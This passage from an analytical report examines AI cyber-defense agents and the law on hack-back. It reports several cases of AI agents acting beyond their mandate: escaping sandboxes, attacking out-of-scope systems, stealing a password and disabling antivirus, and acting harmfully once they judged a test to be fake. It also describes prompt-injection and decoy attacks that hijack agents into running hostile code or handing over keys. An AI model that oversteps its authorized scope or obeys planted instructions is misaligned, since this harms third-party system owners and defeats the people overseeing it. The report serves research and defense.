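The agents that broke into Hugging Face drifted from their stated mandate, because their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program. The Claude incidents are less clearly drift, since Anthropic's prompts didn't name the permitted systems, and that omission is partly to blame. Agents can also take unauthorized actions without a leak in the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorized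 actions there.

Tests that do not assign the model an attack are more relevant to defenders. Anthropic built simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and system operations that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of the sandbox meant to contain it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 tried in 15 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models will evidently test a boundary without being told to attack, but the tendency varies greatly between models.

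The newer models did less well in simulated capture-the-flag exercises whose only solution was out of scope. Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. These rates are probably inflated because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that at least part of the setting was fake.

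A model's training can affect what it does when a task is blocked. In a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight commercial Claude models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating on its scoring attacked in 38 percent of runs. As in emergent misalignment, behavior learned in one setting appeared in another.

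### Hijacking a defender

An attacker can also make a defense agent cause harm by deceiving it. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrate this in AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026). A user asks a coding agent to check an outside software library for security problems. The researchers had hidden a malicious program in the library, disguised it as part of a routine security check, and added documentation recommending the check. The agent judged the program safe and ran it during the review, which let the attacker run commands on the user's machine.

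The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three different models and, unchanged, on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products were in modes that let an AI classifier approve commands it classifies as safe without a person's agreement. The attacker needs no prior access to the user's computer, only a way to get the altered library to the agent, such as compromising a package that many companies use. When AI Now Institute asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained planted instructions, neither found them.

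The AI Now Institute argues that governments and other organizations must reconsider using such agents for cyber defense in critical infrastructure. The demonstration supports that warning for agents that can run the code they inspect, but it does not show how often the attack would succeed. The researchers did not try to break out of a sandbox, although they point out that sandboxes have had flaws.

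Hijacking differs from drift because an outsider chooses the harmful result, whereas a drifting agent crosses a boundary when nobody is trying to make it do so. The hijacked agent in the demonstration was still trying to carry out a security review, and nothing had made it more willing to attack. Without the planted material, it would have had no malicious program to run.

Repeating a run without the hostile input helps to separate what the attacker caused from what the agent chose. In Irregular's backup task, the agent stole a password and turned off the antivirus software that was blocking a malicious user's malware. Without that user there would have been no malware, but the agent might still have done the same if the software had blocked an honest user's harmless file by mistake.

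Attackers could also exploit this tendency. The hints that Lian and colleagues tested were honest advice, but an intruder who can write to a log that a defense agent reads could plant a similar sentence there.

### A defense agent under live attack

A language-model defender with a command line would meet many of the same conditions. Its goal is urgent, and an intruder is trying to block it by changing passwords or disabling tools. It also handles logs and configuration files that may contain working credentials. Part of its task may be impossible within its authorized scope, for example if the attack comes through a supplier's server that the company does not control.

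A defense agent might also mistake a real network for an exercise. Anthropic suggests that training models largely in simulations may bias them toward concluding they are in one whenever they are unsure. Many defense agents are also trained in simulators.

A defender, however, can usually still do something useful when one measure fails, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address or calling a person. The agents given impossible exercises had no permitted way to succeed. An assignment to protect security controls might also make an agent less willing to break them. Neither the incidents nor Irregular's experiments tested whether these differences are enough to keep a defender within its scope.

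An experiment could test this by adapting the design that Lian and colleagues used. In a sealed test network, a defense agent with a command line would protect a company while a red agent attacked through a server belonging to a fictional supplier. The defender's written mandate would cover only the company's machines, but its logs would include a password that opened the supplier's server. Researchers would then vary four conditions separately:

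- whether the attack is still under way or has ended, leaving the same damage;
- whether the permitted countermeasures work, break down or meet a policy refusal;
- whether the prompt demands success or only asks for a report;
- whether the agent can hand the problem to a person.

The main measure would be the share of runs in which the defender entered the supplier's server or disabled a control on its own network. Comparing runs that differ only in whether the attack is still under way would isolate its effect:

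effect of live attack = crossing rate during the attack − crossing rate after it has ended

A positive result would mean the contest itself causes defenders to cross boundaries. If the two rates were equal but well above zero, the obstacle or the prompt would be the more likely cause, and the other comparisons would show which. The network would need to be realistic enough for the agent to treat it as real.

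The experiment would also need many runs. If a defender crossed the boundary 3 percent of the time, the low end of the range Lian and colleagues found without hints, there would be about a 22 percent chance of seeing no crossings in 50 runs. With 100 runs, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

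## Defenses that strike back, hide or spread

Some defensive systems are already designed to break into an attacker's machine, hide on the computers they protect, or copy themselves across networks. People fear the same behavior from a drifting agent. Although these systems behave this way by design rather than through drift, they are relevant because they show what pushes defenders toward attackers' methods, and because an agent with such tools may use them on the wrong target.

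### How far each countermeasure reaches

An AI attacker chooses its next move from what its target sends back, so a defender can influence it by controlling the replies. The options range from stalling to a break-in:

| Countermeasure | Example | What happens outside the defender's network |
|---|---|---|
| Waste the intruder's time | An endless tree of fake folders | The attacker pays for more computing |
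| Mislead it | Fake files that match what it is looking for | The attacker receives false information |
| Redirect it with planted text | Instructions in a decoy's reply | The attacker's agent changes what it does |
| Obtain a credential | A decoy that asks for a secret key | A key leaves the attacker's machine |
| Gain access | Bait that the attacker's agent runs | The defender controls a machine it does not own |

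Defenders stall and mislead an attacker's agent on their own servers. They plant text there too, but its effect depends on the instructions it contains. Telling the agent to keep reading fake folders only prolongs the stalling, but telling it to open its own computer to the defender is a hack-back, even though the attacker's agent runs the command. Like using a tracking file, persuading an agent to hand over a key is harder to classify, because the defender has not entered any machine but now holds something taken from one. Using the key to get into the attacker's accounts would clearly be offensive.

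### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, an early system that could either stall an attacker or strike back. Mantis runs decoy services beside a machine's real ones. When a visitor breaks into a decoy, which the researchers treat as a sign of bad intent, the decoy's reply includes text that a language model reads but a human operator would not see. In one mode, the text sends the attacking agent into an endless fake file system. In the other, it gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

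The researchers tested Mantis against three attack agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. In each run, an agent had up to 30 rounds to break into one of three practice machines. The agents succeeded in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in less than 3 percent of runs with it. Mantis stalled the agent or took over its machine in about 95 percent of the runs where it was used. The hacking platform rates all three practice machines "very easy." Easy machines made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent that finds the real flaw quickly may never touch a decoy.

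The counterattack worked in 148 of 150 runs when the decoy was a fake file server. Pasquini and colleagues found it slightly more reliable than stalling, because it succeeds once the agent runs one program, while stalling has to hold the agent for the rest of the run. A learning defender that could use either tactic and was rewarded only for defeating attackers would therefore have some reason to prefer the counterattack.

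Mantis determines only when to strike. People wrote its decoys and planted text, and the operator picks the mode beforehand. Its designers tested it only on isolated machines and warned that counterattacks raise legal and ethical problems. They also expected careful attackers to run their agents in sandboxes, where a counterattack would achieve little.

### Planted instructions lose their force

Mantis depended on models following instructions in a target's replies, and developers have since trained models to resist this. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of fixed trap, including planted instructions, on six newer models. On average, the traps affected fewer than four of the 20 steps measured.

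The AgentSnare system builds its decoy as the intruder explores. When the intruder opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model invents one that fits what the intruder has already seen. A separate program checks the file for contradictions and real secrets before releasing it. In tests with four attacker models on 15 web applications with known flaws, 49.9 percent of the attackers' tool calls went to the decoy. No attacker exploited a real application in up to three tries, and 89.5 percent of their reports of success relied on fake evidence.

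The small model learned from a simulated attacker. At each step, another model proposed several pieces of bait, and the system simulated the attacker's next move for each and chose the bait that best kept the attacker exploring. The defender therefore became more deceptive through practice against an attacker. However, the researchers deliberately selected for deception, and the model can produce only decoy content, which limits whom it can deceive.

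Deception in general still works on AI attackers, according to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai that compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human testers. It also works without leaving the defender's network, as Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* illustrates. Tracebit, which sells traps like those it tested, gave attack agents limited access to a replica of a company's cloud account. Without traps, the agents reached an objective, such as protected data, in 58 of 60 runs. With nine traps, they did so in 11 of 59 runs and set off an alarm in all 59. For five of the six models tested, the median time to the first alarm was under five minutes. One trap was a fake security report that labeled genuinely vulnerable resources as decoys.

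Extracting data from the attacker's machine has proved harder. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, built a decoy that tracks how persistently an attacking agent probes it and, once the agent seems committed, requests the agent's API key, a secret credential stored on the attacker's side. They ran eight publicly available attack agents six times each. The decoy captured a key in 9 of the 48 runs (18.8 percent), and the attackers' success rate against the real application fell from 95.8 to 79.2 percent.

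All nine keys came from two of the eight agents, one of which had standing instructions to check replies for malicious content. Three others ran on Claude models that recognized the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another, Strix, stored its key where its hacking tools could not reach it, so the key would have been safe even if the model had been fooled. These results cannot be compared directly with those for Mantis, because the tasks differed and each pairing of agent and model had only three runs. But they suggest that a counterattack's success now depends heavily on which agent is attacking and how its developers built it.

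### Breaking into ARTEX

In 2024, defenders had few AI attackers to use such methods on. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) left a decoy server online for about three months. It logged 8,130,731 hacking attempts, only eight of which they attributed to potential AI agents.

By late 2026, criminals around the world were using ARTEX, a tool that plans and carries out intrusions without a person directing each step. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an FBI warning about attacks since at least August, including the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms. The tool's developer withdrew the original code in October, but researchers found 8,427 exposed control panels, most of which first appeared after the withdrawal (*ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*,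 The Hacker News, 2026).

*ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) showed in November that an intended victim can break into the tool. Joensen works for the Danish consultancy Baldur Security. He ran his own copy of ARTEX on the model GLM-5.3 and aimed it at the company's website, where he had left bait. He first got the tool to waste effort attacking itself. Its agent then found and inspected the bait, but refused to run it because it recognized a possible trap. After Joensen revised the bait, the agent ran it and gave him a command line inside the container, the software compartment ARTEX runs in. From there he could shut down the control panel, read its secrets and forge logins.

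Joensen presents this as getting into the attacker's machine, but he documented only one run with one model and did not show an escape from the container to the host computer. Access to the container could still be valuable, because ARTEX keeps its operator's passwords and keys there.

NebuSec, an American company, published similar results on the same day. Its decoys got ARTEX to run planted code in 33 of 36 runs, and a decoy added later succeeded in all eight of its runs. The agent followed none of the eight direct instructions NebuSec planted, but it was fooled by hostile code hidden inside ordinary work, the same method researchers used to hijack the coding agents described earlier. NebuSec chose the scenarios itself, so its success rate does not indicate how often such decoys would catch criminals' agents.

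People designed all of these traps, and Joensen rewrote his after the first refusal. No defense agent decided to attack ARTEX.

ARTEX's behavior was more troubling. In Joensen's tests, it quickly began looking into companies that resembled the target but were outside the assignment. This is probably partly because ARTEX applies its scope limits to its own records but not to the commands its agents run, according to a code review by Café Security Research. An honest tester's copy could therefore stray onto another company's server, and if that company had installed a counterattack, the counterattack would break into the tester's machine.

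### A military agent that has to hide

A defense agent may also have to stay on a machine that an attacker already partly controls. A NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries worked on this problem from 2016 to 2019. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2018) sets out the group's design for an agent aboard a single military vehicle, ship or drone. The agent is meant for situations in which enemy malware has entered the onboard computers, jamming may have cut communications, and nobody aboard has the time or skill to respond.

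The agent has to detect the malware and destroy or weaken it. Since the malware may try to destroy the agent first, the design gives the agent several properties usually associated with malware, each with a limit:

| Property | Why the agent has it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence and self-defense | Enemy malware will try to remove it | A remote controller can change its actions and software, if communications allow |
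| Stealth | Malware cannot easily attack what it cannot find | The agent must report data on its own trustworthiness when asked |
| Destructive action | Defeating malware may require deleting software or data | Only on the agent's own computer, under rules of engagement |
| Self-copying | Military necessity may call for an agent on another machine | Only between friendly computers, in exceptional and specified conditions |

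Like malware, this agent hides and resists removal, but it does so because an intruder, rather than the machine's owner, wants to get rid of it. A follow-up paper, *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019), predicted that both sides would be autonomous agents operating in uncertain and hostile surroundings.

Under the three tests for offensive behavior, an agent that hides on a machine with the owner's permission is not acting offensively. It would be drifting if it also hid from the owner or copied itself to an outside computer. Stealth and self-defense make such drift harder to notice and correct. An intruder with stolen administrator rights can look exactly like an administrator, so an agent that resists removal by intruders may also resist removal by real administrators. The remote controller is the main safeguard, but it cannot reach the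 agent when communications fail, which is the situation the agent is designed for. The agent is also meant to keep learning while in use, which could change its behavior.

Kott and colleagues accept that the agent might break a friendly computer or destroy important data, and they weigh this against the deaths an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. That argument is much weaker for an office network, where people can usually take over and the worst outcome may be a wrongly deleted database. The architecture is also a list of requirements, written when no agent with these abilities existed, so it provides no evidence about how one would behave.

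### Programs that spread in order to repair

The NATO report briefly discusses an old dispute over "good viruses," programs that spread between machines to fix them. Earlier critics had rejected the idea, but Kott and colleagues reply that their agent is different because it copies itself only to authorized, cooperating machines in a military setting. Three well-known programs spread without these limits.

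The worm Welchia appeared in August 2003, a week after another worm, Blaster, had begun infecting Windows computers. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004. But each copy scanned for more machines so heavily that the traffic slowed or blocked whole networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Even when the patch was installed, the computer's owner had not agreed to the break-in or the restart.

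Hajime, a program that researchers discovered in October 2016, spread among routers, cameras and other household devices with weak passwords. It competed with Mirai, which hijacked the same kinds of devices to flood websites with traffic. Hajime closed several of the entry points that Mirai used and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a "white hat," or well-meaning hacker. Kaspersky counted roughly 300,000 infected devices in 2017. Hajime hid its activity and carried no known attack function, but its author could have sent one to every infected device at any time. The protection was temporary, because restarting a device removed Hajime and reopened the entry points.

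In 2017, BrickerBot permanently disabled insecure devices by overwriting their storage, to keep attackers from using them. Its creator claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices and described the project as a kind of chemotherapy for the internet. The owners lost their equipment, and customers of some internet providers lost their connections.

All three programs were offensive despite their authors' stated motives, since they altered machines without the owners' permission. They did what they were written to do, but at least for Welchia, the damage went beyond the plan. It was written to find and fix vulnerable machines without regard for the load on the network. An AI agent with a similar goal and the ability to copy itself could cause the same kind of harm without developing any new behavior.

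### Automatic retaliation and the wrong machine

In an August 2014 *Wired* interview, Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described an NSA program called MonsterMind. He said it would look for foreign attacks in internet traffic, block them and strike back with no person involved. Snowden objected that attackers disguise their location. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. The NSA declined to comment on the program, and it is not publicly known whether MonsterMind ever went into operation.

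A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows how large this problem can be. Suppose a network handles 1,000 sessions, of which 50 are hostile. A detector catches 95 percent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. Attackers route 60 percent of hostile sessions through hijacked machines that belong to other people. The system strikes the source of every session it flags:

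- **Harmless sessions:** 2 percent of 950 gives 19 strikes on ordinary users.
- **Hijacked machines:** 60 percent of the 47.5 hostile sessions detected gives 28.5 strikes on other victims.
- **Attackers' machines:** the remaining 40 percent gives 19 strikes.

Only 19 of the 66.5 strikes, about 29 percent, hit a machine the attacker owns. For each one that does, 2.5 strikes hit somebody else. In general:

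share on target = bd(1 − h) / [bd + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the proportion of sessions that are hostile, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and h the proportion of hostile sessions that pass through hijacked machines. Changing one number at a time shows which matter most:

| Change | Strikes that hit the attacker's machine |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Detector catches every hostile session | 29% |
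| False alarms fall from 2% to 0.2% | 38% |
| No false alarms at all | 40% |
| Only 5 sessions in 1,000 are hostile | 8% |

Better detection barely raises the share of strikes that hit the attacker. Even a perfect detector cannot raise it above 40 percent, because it identifies attacks but not who owns the machines they come from. On a network where attacks are rare, almost every strike would hit an innocent party.

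Decoys avoid part of this problem. Mantis acts only after someone breaks into a decoy, which ordinary users rarely do, so it should produce far fewer false alarms. Bait also takes effect on the machine where the attacker's agent runs it, not on one that only relayed the traffic. But the agent may be running on a hijacked computer or a rented server, so the problem of who owns the machine remains.

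Identifying the AI model behind an attack reveals little about who launched it, because thousands of people may use the same model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents decoys that picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. Its first author had led the work on Mantis two years earlier, but the paper describes counterattacks like those in Mantis as not generally applicable, because they can count as hack-back.

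Supporters of retaliation might accept some mistakes if the threat discouraged attackers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a 2020 paper by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models this trade-off mathematically. In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, who receives an uncertain signal about whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

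In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, which encourages the others to attack because their risk is lower. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if their source is hard to identify. The defender does better by committing to a policy in advance, but the best policy does not always involve retaliating more after every signal.

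An automatic system is one way to make such a commitment, since nobody can back out at the last moment. But the model gives little support for a system that retaliates after every alarm. A secret program cannot deter attackers who do not know about it, and no threat of retaliation can deter the owner of a hijacked machine, who never chose to attack.

### Has a deployed defender hacked back unasked?

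No deployed defense agent in the studies and incidents described so far struck back without being instructed or built to do so. Mantis and AgentTrap choose when to counterattack, but people supplied the method and decided to use it. The agents in the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents did act unasked, but during attack exercises, not in response to an intruder.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence of restraint. Many defense agents cannot act outside their own network. If a company's agent did break into someone else's machine, the company would have legal reasons to keep quiet, and the machine's owner would probably see an ordinary intrusion, with no sign that it came from a defender.

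## What the law lets defenders do outside their own network

Most countries treat breaking into an outside machine as a crime unless the state carries it out or approves it, so a company whose defense agent did this would have reason to keep quiet. The same rule still applies in the United States, where a presidential memorandum of August 2026 brought private companies into offensive operations, but only as government contractors.

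### The American ban on unauthorized access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) explain in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that a separate provision covers anyone who knowingly sends code or a command and intentionally causes damage without authorization. Damage includes making data unavailable, so deleting a file qualifies. Victims can also sue, but they must usually have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating the intrusion counts toward that sum.

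The act has no exception for self-defense. *Cyber Offense*, a Lawfare article by Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, describes a hypothetical email company whose security team has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and found a flaw in its tools. Even if the map is accurate, nobody with authority over those servers has permitted the company to enter them. *Is this hack-back or cyber letters-of-marque?*, from the newsletter cybersect, points out that American law also forbids hacking foreign computers.

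The act exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Companies that take part in disruptive operations have usually gone to court first. The law firm Steptoe describes a 2020 case in which a Virginia court authorized a technology company to disrupt TrickBot, a service that sold criminals access to hijacked machines. The company worked with the military's Cyber Command and helped eliminate 94 percent of the service's servers.

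### What counts as a defensive measure

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company operate a "defensive measure" without going to court, even where another law would forbid it. The company may do this on its own systems or on those of another organization that has consented in writing. A defensive measure is any action, device or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. The definition excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to another party's system, or the information on it, without the owner's consent.

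An endless tree of fake folders on the defender's own server fits this definition. Mantis's counterattack does not, because it gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. The word "substantially" leaves some room for minor effects elsewhere, which is one reason lawyers disagree about tracking files.

The act is in force but will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Hunton, another law firm, describes the short extensions that followed. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other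 industries want Congress to renew the act through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill.

If the act lapsed, companies could still block traffic and run decoys on their own machines, since they can authorize that themselves. But they would lose the act's express permission to monitor traffic and its protection from lawsuits for sharing threat information.

Representative Tom Graves tried to expand what companies could legally do outside their own networks with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version passed. The bill would have given companies a defense against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt an attack on their own network or watch what the attacker was doing. They would have had to notify the FBI first. The defense would not have covered destroying other people's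 data, though a company could arguably have deleted its own stolen files. Anyone harmed by mistake could still have sued.

### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a program in which private American companies carry out operations against foreign criminal groups. The National Coordination Center, a federal body that coordinates work against international crime, runs it under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. An operation goes through several stages:

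1. **Vetting.** The company must meet standards for technical skill, past performance, secure facilities and reliable staff, and sign a contract with one of the two departments. The standards must leave room for small specialist firms as well as large contractors.
2. **Proposal.** The company collects leads from victims or government agencies and proposes an operation against a particular target.
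3. **Checks.** Officials confirm that the target qualifies and that the operation will not disrupt other American operations.
4. **Approval.** The directors review the proposal and give the company written approval and direction before it acts.
5. **Action.** The company carries out the operation under government supervision and reports on it.

The program allows two kinds of operation. A cyber surveillance operation collects information by entering a system without its owner's authorization, with the intent to remain undetected. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or the information on them. Both are offensive behavior as defined earlier.

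If a company discovers that an operation has exceeded its approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit the use of what it collected and immediately notify the center. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The directors cannot approve an operation likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these "critical outcomes." Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum leaves open whether a more senior official could approve such an operation.

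The memorandum does not let companies strike back on their own. A president cannot amend a statute by memorandum, and this one requires the program to comply with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It relies on the Act's exception for law enforcement, which is why almost every provision involves government control. Baker McKenzie (2026) concludes that participating companies gain no authority of their own, and WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) finds no apparent permission for independent hack-back. Companies may take defensive measures that were already lawful. Even if its owner belonged to the program, a defense agent that entered an attacker's server would still break the same rules unless the directors had approved that operation.

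### Disputes over liability, payment and escalation

The directors had until October 11 to write the program's operating procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 15 that the administration was still filling leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect participating companies. A first status report is due by February 8, 2027, but it goes to White House officials. Mayer Brown also mentions a classified annex that contains some of the rules for choosing targets and coordinating operations. Outsiders may therefore learn little about how the program works in practice.

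In *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, Uren (2026) defends the plan as a measured answer to a real problem. According to Hardy's summary in *Missed the Marque* (2026), Uren argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important criminal groups and the military's hackers have other priorities, which leaves a gap that companies could fill. Steptoe adds that courts probably lack the speed and technical expertise to judge and approve operations.

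Hardy accepts that the gap exists but doubts that capable companies will join, partly because of the legal basis. Cooper and Chertoff write that no court has squarely decided whether the law enforcement exception protects a private company working for the government. Even if it does, the exception applies only to the federal hacking law, so companies would still risk liability under state hacking laws, foreign prosecution and private lawsuits. The Supreme Court also recently denied contractors immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize, in a case involving the contractor Fluor.

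WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that government agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to cover a company's losses. There is an exception for "unusually hazardous" risks, but the term usually applies to work such as nuclear projects, and it is unclear whether hacking qualifies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at large companies to stay away while the risks are so poorly defined. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by two analysts who support the program with reservations, recommends that Congress give participants blanket legal protection for the first year. That might attract companies, but without another source of compensation, innocent server owners would bear the cost of mistakes.

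Payment is also unsettled. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in July 2026 would have revived letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships capture enemy vessels, and let hackers split the profits with the government. The memorandum does not provide for profit sharing. Federal agencies generally cannot accept free services, so Cooper and Chertoff expect later contract offers to include payment terms. Aspen Digital argues that the bond repeats the logic of letters of marque and that the program is constitutionally flawed because the Constitution gives Congress the power to grant such letters. The memorandum, however, relies on law enforcement powers.

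The risk of escalation depends largely on who is targeted. A group qualifies as a target unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under a foreign government's direction, and officials must assume it is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS and Hardy both describe the program as excluding state-linked groups, but the actual exclusion is narrower. A gang that a government protects or occasionally hires could still be a target. DiMolfetta (2026) explains in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that criminal and state groups are especially hard to tell apart in Russia. A company might therefore believe it was disrupting criminals while Moscow saw an American attack on its own operatives.

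The critic Ottenheimer told CyberScoop that the presumption encourages people "to know as little as possible" so that operations can go ahead. CSIS worries instead that working out a group's ties could take months and the chance to act would pass. Faster approval leaves less time to find out whom an operation will provoke. CSIS suggests starting with a low-risk pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency. The companies themselves could also face retaliation, and some have told policymakers that they fear for their employees if drug cartels become targets.

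### Japan, Britain and France

Japan passed an active cyber defense law in May 2025 that allows the government to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. Specially designated police officers do this work, and the prime minister can assign the most organized foreign attacks to the armed forces. An independent commission must normally approve each action, but officers can act first and report afterwards when there is no time to get approval. If the server is abroad, they must consult the foreign minister. Companies that run essential services have to report intrusions, but the law does not let them enter anyone else's machines.

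Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 prohibits unauthorized access and unauthorized acts that impair a computer, even when someone in Britain targets a computer abroad. It has no exception for a company that hacks back at its attacker. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defense for researchers who find and report flaws, a much narrower activity than hacking back.

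France distinguishes particularly clearly between the state and companies. Its defense code allows state services to enter the systems behind a major attack to analyze the attack and neutralize its effects. In 2018, France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a nonbinding declaration whose supporters agree to take steps against hack-back by private companies.

The memorandum brings American policy closer to these laws than the word "privateers," used in some news reports, suggests. In all four countries, the state decides when someone may disable an outside server. Unlike the other three, the United States lets private companies carry out that decision, and the memorandum has no emergency procedure like Japan's for acting before approval.

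### Rules between governments

International law mostly governs what states do to one another, so the first question is whether a state is responsible for an act. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The American program is designed to give the government that control. The same control that protects a company under the hacking law therefore makes the United States responsible under international law for what the company does.

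States disagree about whether entering a foreign server without causing serious harm breaks international law. France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that another state violates French sovereignty if it causes digital effects on French territory. The British government considers sovereignty a principle and holds that no specific rule forbids such intrusions, although other rules prohibit coercive interference and the use of force. France could therefore consider an American operation on a server in France unlawful even if Britain considered it lawful.

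A state may respond to another state's wrongdoing with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make that state stop or repair the harm. A countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. It is available only against the state responsible, which is hard to identify when attackers disguise their location. If a criminal gang acts alone, there may be no responsible state, unless the country it works from has failed in a duty to stop it. Companies cannot take countermeasures on their own account.

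Necessity, the other main justification, does not require the state to know who attacked. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Disabling a server that was about to shut down a country's hospitals might meet this test, but disabling one to stop ordinary theft from a company would not.

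These rules barely cover how much of an operation a machine may decide. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Its 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so this requirement does not apply to a cyber defense agent, though military cyber operations are still subject to the law of war and other Pentagon rules. Even without that exclusion, the directive would not bind the Justice Department or Homeland Security.

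### An agent deletes stolen files abroad

Suppose thieves copy an American company's design files to a server they rent from a French hosting firm. Without any government's approval, the company's defense agent finds a working password for the server, logs in and deletes the files.

Neither the hosting firm nor the thieves who rented the server authorized the agent to enter. The deletion cannot count as a defensive measure under the 2015 act, because the agent deleted data on someone else's system without consent. French law separately prohibits fraudulent access to a computer system and fraudulent deletion of its data. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would not have changed those prohibitions if it had passed.

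Software cannot be a defendant, so responsibility would have to fall on the company, its employees, the agent's supplier or the developer of the underlying model. Under the American hacking law, much depends on whether a person intended the access:

| What the company did | Did a person intend the access? | Probable result under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to delete stolen files wherever it found them | Yes | Criminal charges and a lawsuit under the hacking law are both possible |
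| Gave the agent a general command line after tests showed it leaving the network | Disputed | Prosecution is difficult, but a negligence claim is stronger |
| Limited the agent to its own network and tested the limit | Probably not | The hacking law probably does not apply, and negligence is harder to prove |
| Ran the agent in a government-approved operation that did not include this server | Probably not | Immunity is doubtful, and the company may lose its bond |

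The case in the second row would be the hardest to decide. Prosecutors could argue that the company deliberately avoided learning what its agent would do. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 2011, they would have to show that someone believed the fact in question was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it; carelessness would not be enough. The main evidence would be test reports, prompts and ignored warnings. The agent's written reasoning might also show that it recognized the server as out of bounds, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack. However, courts have not settled whether a program's apparent knowledge can count as its owner's.

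The law has a gap for true drift, shown in the third row. The British offense requires a person to know that the access is unauthorized, and the French one requires awareness of acting without a right. If an agent ignores a clear limit that its operators reasonably expected to hold, there may be no guilty person in any of the three countries. An operator who has already seen this happen would find it much harder to argue that they lacked the required knowledge.

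The hosting firm could sue for negligence without proving intent, but it would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss the law recognizes. If the agent deleted only the stolen files, the loss might be no more than the cost of an investigation. If it also erased another customer's backups, that customer would have a much larger claim. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

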